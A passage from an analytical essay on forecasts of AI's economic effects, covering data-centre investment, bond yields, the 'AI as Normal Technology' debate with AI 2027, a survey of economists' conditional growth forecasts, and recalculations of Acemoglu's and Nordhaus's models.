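The 2.7 measures what managers believe, assuming they invest rationally. In slides presenting the paper, Wachter and Wachter say the alternative to a productivity boom is "the largest misallocation of capital in history". Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers then needed, and their spending would have looked like evidence of a boom by the same method. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, listed doubts about whether AI investment is sustainable among the main risks to the world economy (BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026)).

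Competition could inflate the figure even if every manager is rational. If one company will win most of the market, each may build enough for the share it hopes to win, and together they build too much. Wachter and Wachter test this by assuming that each company expects to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain then ranges from 2 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so each company's spending still requires a large gain. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers can justify doubling its capacity without any rise in the sector's productivity.

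Other biases lower the estimate. The calculation leaves out xAI and several smaller data-centre companies, and assumes that the last dollar invested earns no extra profit. Cautious managers, or companies that limit capacity to keep prices high, would also invest less than the technology justifies. On balance, the estimate is best treated as a minimum for what the managers believe and a probable maximum for what is true.

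### Can both signals be right?

Company spending on data centres can pay off if customers buy enough computing, even in an economy that is only slightly richer. Long-term interest rates depend instead on the whole population's consumption over decades. In the moderate scenario, GDP ends up 5% higher, which adds an average of less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over the life of a 30-year bond. Under the Ramsey rule with γ = 1, this raises the 30-year rate by the same amount. Weighting all three scenarios by their probabilities gives a rise of about 0.7 points, excluding any booms after 2030.

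Wachter and Wachter calculate that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, even though expected long-run growth is about 7% a year. The growth comes in rare jumps that may never happen. A bond's fixed payment is most valuable if they don't, so cautious people keep buying bonds, which holds the rate down. The extra return investors demand on shares rises by about 3 points. If people were less cautious, with risk aversion of 1 instead of 3, the safe rate would rise by almost 2 points.

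Government bond yields could rise even less than the safe rate does. The two economists calculate that an extra 2 percentage points of growth a year would cut US government debt from about 120% of GDP to 65% over 30 years, compared with no AI. Lenders would then worry less about default, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in yields.

So a real yield of around 3% is compatible with the five companies' spending and with a modest chance of something much larger. It is hard to reconcile with confidence in explosive growth within 20 years, since an 80% chance of such growth would put the rate at 6.6% in the earlier example. Anyone with that confidence has to believe that bond investors are mistaken or that most of the gains will go to people who don't buy bonds.

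## The "AI as Normal Technology" account of slow diffusion

A data centre earns back its cost only if people find enough uses for it. Most of the growth models treat this adoption step briefly or assume it will happen as fast as it did for an earlier technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus on it in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Without using a growth equation, they describe the stages between a new AI method and its effect on the economy, and conclude that the whole sequence will take decades even if the methods improve very fast.

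Narayanan and Kapoor count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They argue that AI is not exceptional enough to escape the delays that held up earlier inventions.

### Four stages and what slows each one

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage. The last column draws on the essay.

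| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Hardware costs; researchers crowding into the same few ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Errors in real use; knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Redesigning firms, rules and laws |

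The argument depends least on the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. But AI brings benefits only when people use it, so Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

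Turning a method into a product takes longer when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better driving allows more driving, which produces more data. This has taken over two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. Developers of AI agents that book travel or deal with customers face a milder version of the same problem. Much of a company's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

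Benchmarks mostly don't measure these difficulties. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, which rewards recall of legal knowledge. A lawyer's more valuable work, such as preparing a court filing, has no single correct answer and is therefore hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tasks that are easiest to test are generally the least like professional work. They prefer trials in which professionals use AI on realistic tasks. These trials usually find modest gains.

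Their evidence on high-stakes uses comes partly from a sepsis prediction tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so in testing its inputs included part of the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, including criminal risk and insurance. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

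"AI as Normal Technology" attributes the lag in adopting newer methods largely to safety. But organisations might also keep simple methods because complex ones don't predict people's behaviour much better. In that case, the lag would reflect the limits of the newer technology rather than slow adoption of something that works.

Electrification is a clearer example because the technology worked. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric generators were everywhere but did not show up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Engineers and managers had to work out these changes by experiment,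 one industry at a time.

Firms seem to face similar problems with AI. In interviews for the OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, organisations that help firms adopt AI said that managers struggle to see how it could help their business, doubt that it will pay, and underestimate how much of the firm they would have to change. Some changes are beyond any one firm's control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that US air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

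### Decades, but with what effect on growth?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, but they give no probabilities and no growth rate. Their "decades" could mean two decades or six. They also don't say how large the total gain will be, which matters as much as its speed. Spreading three possible gains evenly over different periods gives the following extra growth per year.

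| Total gain in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Tenfold | 26% | 12% | 5.9% |

Slow diffusion makes Davidson's 30% growth very unlikely, since even a tenfold gain would have to arrive within a decade to bring growth close to that rate. But it doesn't imply effects as small as Acemoglu's unless the total gain is also small. Electricity took 40 years to produce measurable productivity gains, and a tenfold gain over 40 years would still raise growth far more than any of the task-based estimates.

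The essay makes one argument about size, similar to the one in the weak-link models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI won't suddenly automate a vast part of the economy, because the set of valuable human tasks keeps changing.

Their most specific predictions are about capability. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even these predictions are open to dispute, because they admit they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as impatience. They also consider some existing persuasion tests too easy, including one in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily.

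### Exchanges with the authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published the same month as the essay, describes AI systems taking over AI research and soon becoming far more capable than people. The project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that the essay looks at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract worth millions and staff training, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just ask ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

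In their view, general-purpose AI also needs less reorganisation than electricity did. A lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal, without the firm buying special equipment or changing its procedures. That makes early use easy, but large gains may still be hard to get, because factory owners could also install electric power without rearranging the factory, and those who did gained little.

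Narayanan and Kapoor reply that making AI available is different from people changing how they work. Their guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but for some this meant transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Timing alone can't explain the gap between 12% and 76%. The surveys probably asked different questions of different doctors, and neither figure shows how often doctors rely on the answers.

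AI might also help to deploy itself. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's systems, and the AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help cut through bureaucracy. The project also notes that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. If AI needed as little data as a teenager, the two-decade loop for self-driving cars could become very short. This is a good reply to part of the essay, because it shows that products can be slow to develop because today's AI learns inefficiently. It is a weaker reply to the essay's argument about the adaptation stage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that improving an AI system's design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation and the social costs of experimenting on people.

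The last objection is that AI companies face little regulation and use their own latest models immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't delay them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two, automation will expand each leading lab's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this, since their argument allows for rapid progress in methods, and acceleration inside the labs need not show up in GDP. But their argument would be much weaker if the research produced systems that could learn any job as quickly as a capable new employee.

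Both sides accept this dividing line. Their joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), defines "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best humans, and does virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* side agrees that AI will be a broadly normal technology until it gets close to that point. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, their own view will have failed or stopped being useful.

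Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it requires experience of the real world, which takes time to collect. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

Before then, the two sides predict similar things. Both thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Both also thought the world would probably look basically the same in early 2029, and neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of that year. Some of them spent two days at a July 2025 workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Modest economic effects before 2029 would therefore be little reason to prefer one account to the other.

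### What changed in 2026

The original essay argued that its claims about economic effects applied no matter how fast AI methods improved. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI began to improve itself recursively. By July 2026, Narayanan had made this exception part of the main claim, telling a machine-learning conference that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, perhaps through recursive self-improvement.

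In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan still expects the effects to take decades. He also told the conference that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The change makes the framework more cautious but harder to test, since a supporter could describe rapid change caused by self-improving AI as the stated exception. The definition in the joint essay is more useful because it specifies what would count as failure.

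In September, Anthropic published a chart estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Narayanan responded that delegating tasks isn't the same as making faster progress. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, leaving people the hard-to-define work between those tasks. He adds that researchers who all use similar models may converge on similar ideas, so each could produce more while the field advances more slowly. The chart doesn't show whether progress sped up, because it measures only who does the work.

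### How quickly firms and workers are adopting AI

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses about AI. It originally asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau later widened the question to use in any business function, which also counts companies that use AI only for marketing or accounts. This made the share much higher, so a chart joining the two series shows a jump caused mostly by the change in wording.

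Even the consistent part of the series supports very different forecasts. A straight line through its two points reaches half of all firms in about 2038, while a standard S-curve through the same points, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches half in late 2029. Neither date is a forecast of when firms will have reorganised around AI, because a firm counts as a user if it used AI once in the two weeks.

AI use looks more modest when measured in hours than in number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it. If that gain stayed the same and AI use rose to half of all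 working hours, productivity would rise by 12.5%.

Comparisons with earlier technologies also depend on how adoption is measured. Generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of its first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached 20% in three. But computers were expensive, while chatbots can be free, and people who bought computers may have used them for many more hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think a measure that accounted for these differences could show that AI has spread more slowly. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

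ChatGPT's early growth doesn't settle the matter either. It reached 100 million users in about two months, but according to the guide it apparently took another year to reach 200 million, adding users at about a sixth of the initial monthly rate. People can try a chatbot in an afternoon, and neither period is long enough to show how fast firms reorganise.

### Slow adoption or limited AI?

Low use of AI supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account only if the AI would have been worth using more. Much of their usage data comes from 2024, when models were considerably weaker. Workers who used them for an hour a week may have judged correctly that they weren't much help with the rest of their work. Continued low use would be better evidence of slow adoption now that models are more capable.

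One example does separate the two explanations. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered better "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then began switching between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. Users' habits had kept use low, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with one product change. Some barriers to adoption may therefore take much less time to remove than factories took to rebuild.

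Software engineering is a further test, because AI's abilities there have improved quickly and programmers are comfortable with new tools. In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies and teams, which people had only hoped for or feared a year earlier. Adoption at those companies took far less than decades. Yet he reports that they ship software only moderately faster, with no clear improvement for users. Demirer and colleagues found much the same when they compared coding with releases. If other professions follow the same path, surveys could show nearly every firm using AI within a few years while productivity hardly changes.

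## What economists forecast when they assume rapid AI progress

An economist may forecast ordinary growth because they doubt that very capable AI is coming, or because they expect it to change the economy slowly. Most of the models so far don't show which reason applies. Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate the two.

The survey collected forecasts from October 2025 to February 2026. Its respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy research (the "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and 401 members of the US public. They took about eight hours on average to answer the questions. For each economic outcome, they first gave an unconditional forecast, based on everything they believed, and then a forecast under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

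| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all of those that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need ordinary editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
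| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Help in any home or factory in the world |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

AI counts as having an ability only if it is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts, looking back at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match to what had happened. The four groups gave the rapid scenario similar probabilities. AI experts gave it 16%, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%.

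### The growth forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast for annual US GDP growth, averaged over the five years before each date. The last column gives the 80% interval, which runs from the respondents' median 10th-percentile forecast to their median 90th-percentile forecast.

| | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid | 80% interval, 2050 rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
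| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group's median forecast is close to Davidson's 30%. When the economists assume the rapid scenario, their growth forecast for the late 2040s rises by only one percentage point. The higher growth would still add up over time, making US GDP 25% higher in 2050 than in their unconditional forecast. The closest precedent for growth in the rapid scenario is the post-war boom of 1951–73, when growth averaged 4.1% a year.

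The economists are more optimistic than most official forecasters. Eight of nine government and private forecasts for the late 2020s are around 2%, and two for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists expect TFP to grow 2.5% a year in the late 2040s under rapid progress, compared with 1.1% under slow progress. This 1.4-point difference is about twenty times the boost Acemoglu calculates for the coming decade and twice Aghion and Bunel's, though it applies to a later period and to far more capable AI.

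### Why economists expect so little

In their written explanations, economists most often said that the gains from new technologies arrive late, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Some cited shortages of energy and chips and the time it takes to build data centres. One wrote that "power plants and robots need to be built first". Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of AI's contribution. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so.

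Some economists also thought rapid progress could reduce GDP, through war, social unrest, human extinction or many people leaving work. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario therefore average over disasters as well as booms.

An ageing population lowers growth in every scenario, so it can explain why a forecast is low but not why rapid AI progress would change the forecast so little. If anything, ageing should matter least when machines can do the work of the missing workers. Thinking Aides' *Groupthink*, a blog post that a linguist drafted with AI help, makes the related complaint that the economists confused forces that offset AI's gains with shortages that prevent its use.

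Adoption delays are a good explanation for the 2030 forecasts. But to explain 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, they would have to last more than 15 years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks. Electricity took longer than that to spread, so the idea isn't absurd, but it is a stronger claim than that adoption takes time.

The survey covers growth only in 2025–29 and 2045–49, so its forecasts could also leave out a boom in the 2030s. One economist expected AI to raise growth most while industries were adopting it, and much less afterwards. Someone who expected the tenfold jump in output that Erdil and Besiroglu describe could still have forecast ordinary growth for both periods.

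### Splitting the disagreement into parts

Karger and colleagues then asked whether respondents disagreed mainly about AI or about its economic effects. They measured this with variance, the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean, in four steps:

1. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, once for the unconditional case and once for the rapid scenario.
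2. From these and the person's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what the person must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They dropped anyone whose answers couldn't fit together, which removed 7% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and 16% for 2050.
3. They pooled the distributions, as if drawing a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then a growth rate.
4. They split the variance of the pooled result by its sources.

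Two of the four sources are each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen and their uncertainty about growth within a scenario. The third is disagreement between people about growth in a given scenario, which the researchers interpret as disagreement about AI's effects. The fourth is disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is, that is, about the pace of AI.

They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Here, disagreement about pace makes up 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects 3%, so the method doesn't automatically attribute more of the variance to effects.

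The economists' real answers gave the opposite result.

| Outcome | Own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Labour-force participation, 2030 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | 60% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2030 | 86% | 14% | 0.5% |
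| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2050 | 81% | 19% | 0.1% |

Most of the variance comes from people being unsure of their own forecasts. Disagreement about effects is greater for later years, especially for labour-force participation, the share of adults who have or are looking for a job. Among AI experts, this disagreement accounts for 62% of the variance in forecasts of participation in 2050, more than their own uncertainty does.

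Two simpler comparisons give a similar result. Growth forecasts were only slightly higher among economists who thought rapid progress more likely than their colleagues did. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the same questions to a separate group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median economist there gave rapid progress a 20% probability, twice the median in the main survey, but the median growth forecast was the same for 2030, at 2.5%, and only half a percentage point higher for 2050, at 3.0%.

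### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Tom Cunningham's 2025 claim that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham, who later led the METR-backed paper on self-improving AI, thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI's abilities would grow. He thought other questions, such as how quickly AI spreads or how well its services replace human ones, mattered much less to the dispute.

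The two conclusions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the 0.3% depends on what respondents believe about AI's effects. Disagreement about pace enters the calculation as

variance of the rapid-scenario probabilities × (growth if rapid − growth if not)²

The economists' average forecasts for 2050 imply that growth would differ by only about 1.4 percentage points depending on the pace of AI progress, so giving rapid progress a 5% or a 30% chance makes little difference to a growth forecast. If they had all expected a difference of about 12 points, and nothing else had changed, they would have disagreed as much about the pace of progress as about its effect on growth. At Davidson's 30% growth, disagreement about pace would have made up more than four fifths of the total.

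So Cunningham could be right about people who expect advanced AI to transform growth but wrong about these 69 economists, few of whom expect that. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme views in the industry. They also capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions to stop outliers from dominating the variance, although some experts forecast much higher growth.

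The timing of the questions is also a problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth period ends at the start of that year, so rapid progress has little time to affect it. The second period begins 14 years after the scenarios end. Two people who both assume rapid progress to 2030 may still disagree about whether AI then stalls or keeps improving, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about economics.

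For example, in the critique *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), the superforecaster who blogs as Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress to 2030 is moderate or rapid. In the parallel LEAP survey, he forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80% interval of 11% to 85%. Much of his disagreement with the other superforecasters about 2050 is therefore about an AI timeline, but it would be counted as disagreement about AI's effects. He thinks his disagreement about 2030 is mostly about how fast AI spreads, which matches what the researchers found.

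Bayesian Investor also doubts that anyone can separate capability from adoption so far ahead. If AI can run most of a new company, it can spread through new competitors without existing firms having to reorganise first.

A smaller flaw is that the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagreed more about these two than about the rapid one. It therefore also counts any resulting difference in growth as disagreement about effects. By a rough calculation, this would explain less than a tenth of that column, because the economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by less than a percentage point.

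Karger and colleagues discuss a similar weakness, which is that one respondent may imagine AI that only just qualifies as rapid while another imagines something far more advanced. They think this had little effect, because respondents' written explanations showed similar readings of the scenarios. Those who departed from the text mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This is a reasonable answer for 2030, but it doesn't address what respondents assumed about the following two decades.

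There is fairly good evidence that economists' forecasts for the next few years differ mainly because they disagree about AI's effects. The survey doesn't show how much of the disagreement in their 2050 forecasts is about AI.

### Did respondents believe the rapid scenario?

Some forecasts are hard to reconcile with AI that outperforms people at most tasks and costs no more than their wages. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects business and office occupations to employ 20% of the labour force in 2050, about the same as in 2025, and unemployment to be 6%. The median economist also expects generative AI to assist 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, while superforecasters expect only 33% in 2050. If a forecast of assisted hours is low because AI does whole jobs alone, it is surprising that office work keeps its share of employment.

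The instructions may partly explain this, because they left room for slow adoption, so someone could accept the scenario fully and still expect little change. Respondents still adjusted their forecasts. Economists' median forecast for labour-force participation in 2050 falls from 58% to 55% under rapid progress, compared with about 62% today, and their 80% interval for growth widens.

Bayesian Investor suspects that many respondents imagined AI progress halting around 2030, which would spare them from making unusual forecasts for later years. He also thinks they relied too heavily on past growth rates. Karger and colleagues accept this second possibility, because the survey page displayed historical data prominently beside the questions. Superforecasters named historical growth trends as their main consideration. Past rates, though usually a good guide, are least useful in a scenario chosen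 because it is unprecedented.

### What the medians hide

The 80% interval of 1% to 7% describes a typical economist's uncertainty, but economists differ a good deal. A quarter of them put their 90th percentile for growth in 2050 under rapid progress at 10% or more. When Karger and colleagues pool all the economists' distributions, the 90th percentile is 8.4%.

The AI experts are more divided. Under rapid progress, a quarter of them give a central forecast of about 3% growth or less in the late 2040s, and another quarter give 10% or more. The median of 5.3% represents neither view well. Growth of 10% is only a third of Davidson's threshold, but it would double the economy every seven years.

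### Who answered, and who paid

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 121 of them (2.5%) are in the final sample. Only two of the 69 economists in the sample come from the group of well-known economists, which includes Nobel laureates, and 63% have never published in a top-five economics journal. Karger and colleagues nevertheless call the economists "leading" in their public summary of the study.

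The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave extra weight to underrepresented groups to correct for this, which lowered the median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress from 4.0% to the headline figure of 3.5%. The correction is sensible, but it can't account for differences in opinion between economists of the same age and region who did and didn't reply.

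The response rate was lower still in the AI industry, where 30 people completed the survey from a list of about 2,200 that included some duplicates. Bayesian Investor would have expected typical AI experts to forecast growth five or ten times as high for 2050. He wonders whether the employees who took part were the ones who saw the least impact from AI. Nobody can check this without answers from the others, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat 5.3% as the AI industry's view.

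The public's answers are probably the least reliable. Thinking Aides objects that ordinary respondents had to guess what an imaginary panel of experts would conclude, and did so for a fraction of the economists' pay ($30 to $40 for the whole survey, compared with $100 an hour). About 40% of the public's growth forecasts were too inconsistent to use in the variance calculation.

Open Philanthropy's funding is unlikely to have biased the growth results towards its views. Its researchers had argued for taking 30% growth seriously, but the survey found almost no support for such growth among economists.

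### What GDP leaves out

If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect output per hour worked to grow by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s. They expect GDP to grow more slowly than that because fewer people will have jobs.

GDP growth also doesn't show who benefits, and a forecast of modest growth can go with large changes in how people live and what they own. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists' forecasts put GDP in 2050 at about 2.3 times its 2025 level, but the median household's income rises only from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000, after inflation. The richest tenth of households own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023, and workers' share of business output falls from 55% to 45%. The economists also expect average life satisfaction to fall slightly. AI experts forecast faster growth than the economists do but a lower median income, $95,000.

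Some respondents thought GDP would stop being a useful measure in a radically changed world. One economist entered 20% growth for a best case in which everyone has material abundance, and added that such numbers become "somewhat meaningless". Others weren't sure whether statisticians would count economic activity in space. If any of these respondents gave a moderate figure because no figure seemed right, the survey understates how much change they expect.

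### The scenarios and AI in late 2026

AI has moved quickly since the survey closed, especially in software. Narayanan reported in September that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, which suggests that it has passed the slow scenario's test of completing half of all eight-hour freelance jobs. The moderate scenario's test is harder because AI must complete almost any job of up to five days, including the parts that Narayanan says people still do. If Anthropic's estimate of how much of its own research Claude leads is roughly right, AI also does more in AI research than the literature reviews and data cleaning described in the slow scenario.

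Each scenario combines progress in software with progress in robotics, but the first gives little indication of the second. By 2030, AI could meet the rapid scenario's tests for software and office work while robots still struggled in unfamiliar homes. The panel would then have to choose one scenario for a world that matched none of them, and the result would not be a clean test of the economists' rapid-scenario forecasts. Modest growth would also be much less surprising in that world than in the rapid scenario, because physical work would be a weak link of the kind Jones and Tonetti model.

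## What changes when the two sides exchange assumptions

The survey asked economists to assume rapid AI progress and recorded how far their growth forecasts moved. We can test the models in a similar way by putting one side's inputs into the other side's equations. Unless attributed to a source, the figures below are new calculations from the published equations, not published results. They show what the equations imply for given inputs, but not how likely those inputs are.

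### Extreme inputs in Acemoglu's formula

Someone who expects very capable AI would raise three of the four factors that Acemoglu multiplies: exposure to AI, the share of exposed work worth automating, and the saving on labour. In the table, these three rise in two stages, while labour's share of costs stays at his 53.5%.

| Inputs | Total TFP gain | Extra growth a year, for ten years |
|---|---|---|
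| Acemoglu's own | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| AI affects every task and saves 27% of labour costs | 14% | 1.4 points |
| AI affects every task and removes all labour costs | 54% | 4.4 points |

Even if all human work became free, the formula would add 4.4 percentage points a year to growth, far below Davidson's 30%. The extra growth would end after the tenth year, because the formula leaves out reinvestment and any effect of better technology on research.

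Hulten's theorem is also the wrong formula for changes this large. It gives a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line with the slope the curve has at its starting point. That works for small changes, but the result of larger ones depends on how easily labour and capital replace each other, which the formula leaves out. The next table compares the formula's results with those of a constant-elasticity production function in which labour becomes more productive and the amount of capital stays the same.

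| Saving on all labour | Acemoglu's formula | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 14% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| 90% | 48% | 39% | 93% | 243% |
| 100% | 54% | 39% | 115% | no limit |

The formula is a close approximation at every elasticity when the saving is 27%, even if AI affects the whole economy. It is much less reliable for a saving of 100%, where the true gain could be less than the 54% it gives, or could be unlimited.

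With an elasticity of 0.5 and free labour, output rises to 2.15 times its old level. Labour no longer limits output, so from then on output is proportional to capital, and investment can keep raising it. If capital was worth three years of output before this rise, the economy saves 20% of its output, and 5% of capital wears out each year, output would then grow by about 9% a year for as long as people kept saving, even without further technical progress. Research feedback of the kind Davidson describes would raise that rate over time. The 9% estimate is too high in one respect, because it leaves out the chips and electricity that the AI would need.

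With Acemoglu's inputs, adding investment changes the result very little. But his method of accounting for investment divides by one minus capital's share of income, which is zero if labour costs nothing, so it fails in that case. The missing feedback loops therefore matter little if AI affects 5% of the economy, but they determine the result if it affects everything.

### Faster technical change in Nordhaus's model

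Nordhaus's model can produce accelerating growth, so someone who expects fast AI progress can use it without changing its structure. At his elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income grows about a fifth as fast as effective capital per worker. If effective capital grows by 12% a year, close to the starting point of his simulation, the ratio grows by about 2.3% a year, compared with about 8.4% if effective capital grows by 50% a year.

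The table shows how long capital's share of income takes to rise from 30% to 80%, the level at which his simulated economy passes 20% growth.

| Elasticity between capital and labour | Effective capital grows 12% a year | Effective capital grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 years | 11 years |
| 1.25 | 99 years | 28 years |
| 1.1 | 217 years | 61 years |
| 0.75 | never (share falls to 5% in 56 years) | never (share falls to 5% in 16 years) |

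These times assume that effective capital grows at a constant rate. In the full model, faster growth leads to more capital, which shortens them. If the capital stock initially grows by 2% a year, the times at an elasticity of 1.25 are closer to 60 and 16 years.

Faster progress shortens the time to a singularity by a factor of about 3.6 at every elasticity above one in the table. With Nordhaus's equations and 50% growth, a singularity would be decades away, and someone could reach that conclusion without disagreeing with him about economics.

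But 50% is hard to defend as an input for all capital. With capital earning 30% of income, it would raise output growth by 15 percentage points immediately, which hasn't happened. Most capital, such as buildings and vehicles, improves more slowly than computer chips. It is fairer to apply the 50% to computers alone, which earn about 3% of private-sector output in Jones and Tonetti's data. At an elasticity of 1.25, their share would then take about 60 years to reach 80%, and in those data it has been falling.

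With an elasticity below one, faster progress instead shrinks capital's share towards zero sooner. At an elasticity of 0.75, better capital alone could raise output to at most 2.9 times its starting level. If effective capital grew 50% a year, output would still reach 2.5 times its starting level in the first 16 years, an average of about 6% growth a year, before growth faded. No rich country has had such a boom in modern times, and it would happen in the version of the model that Nordhaus associates with stagnation.

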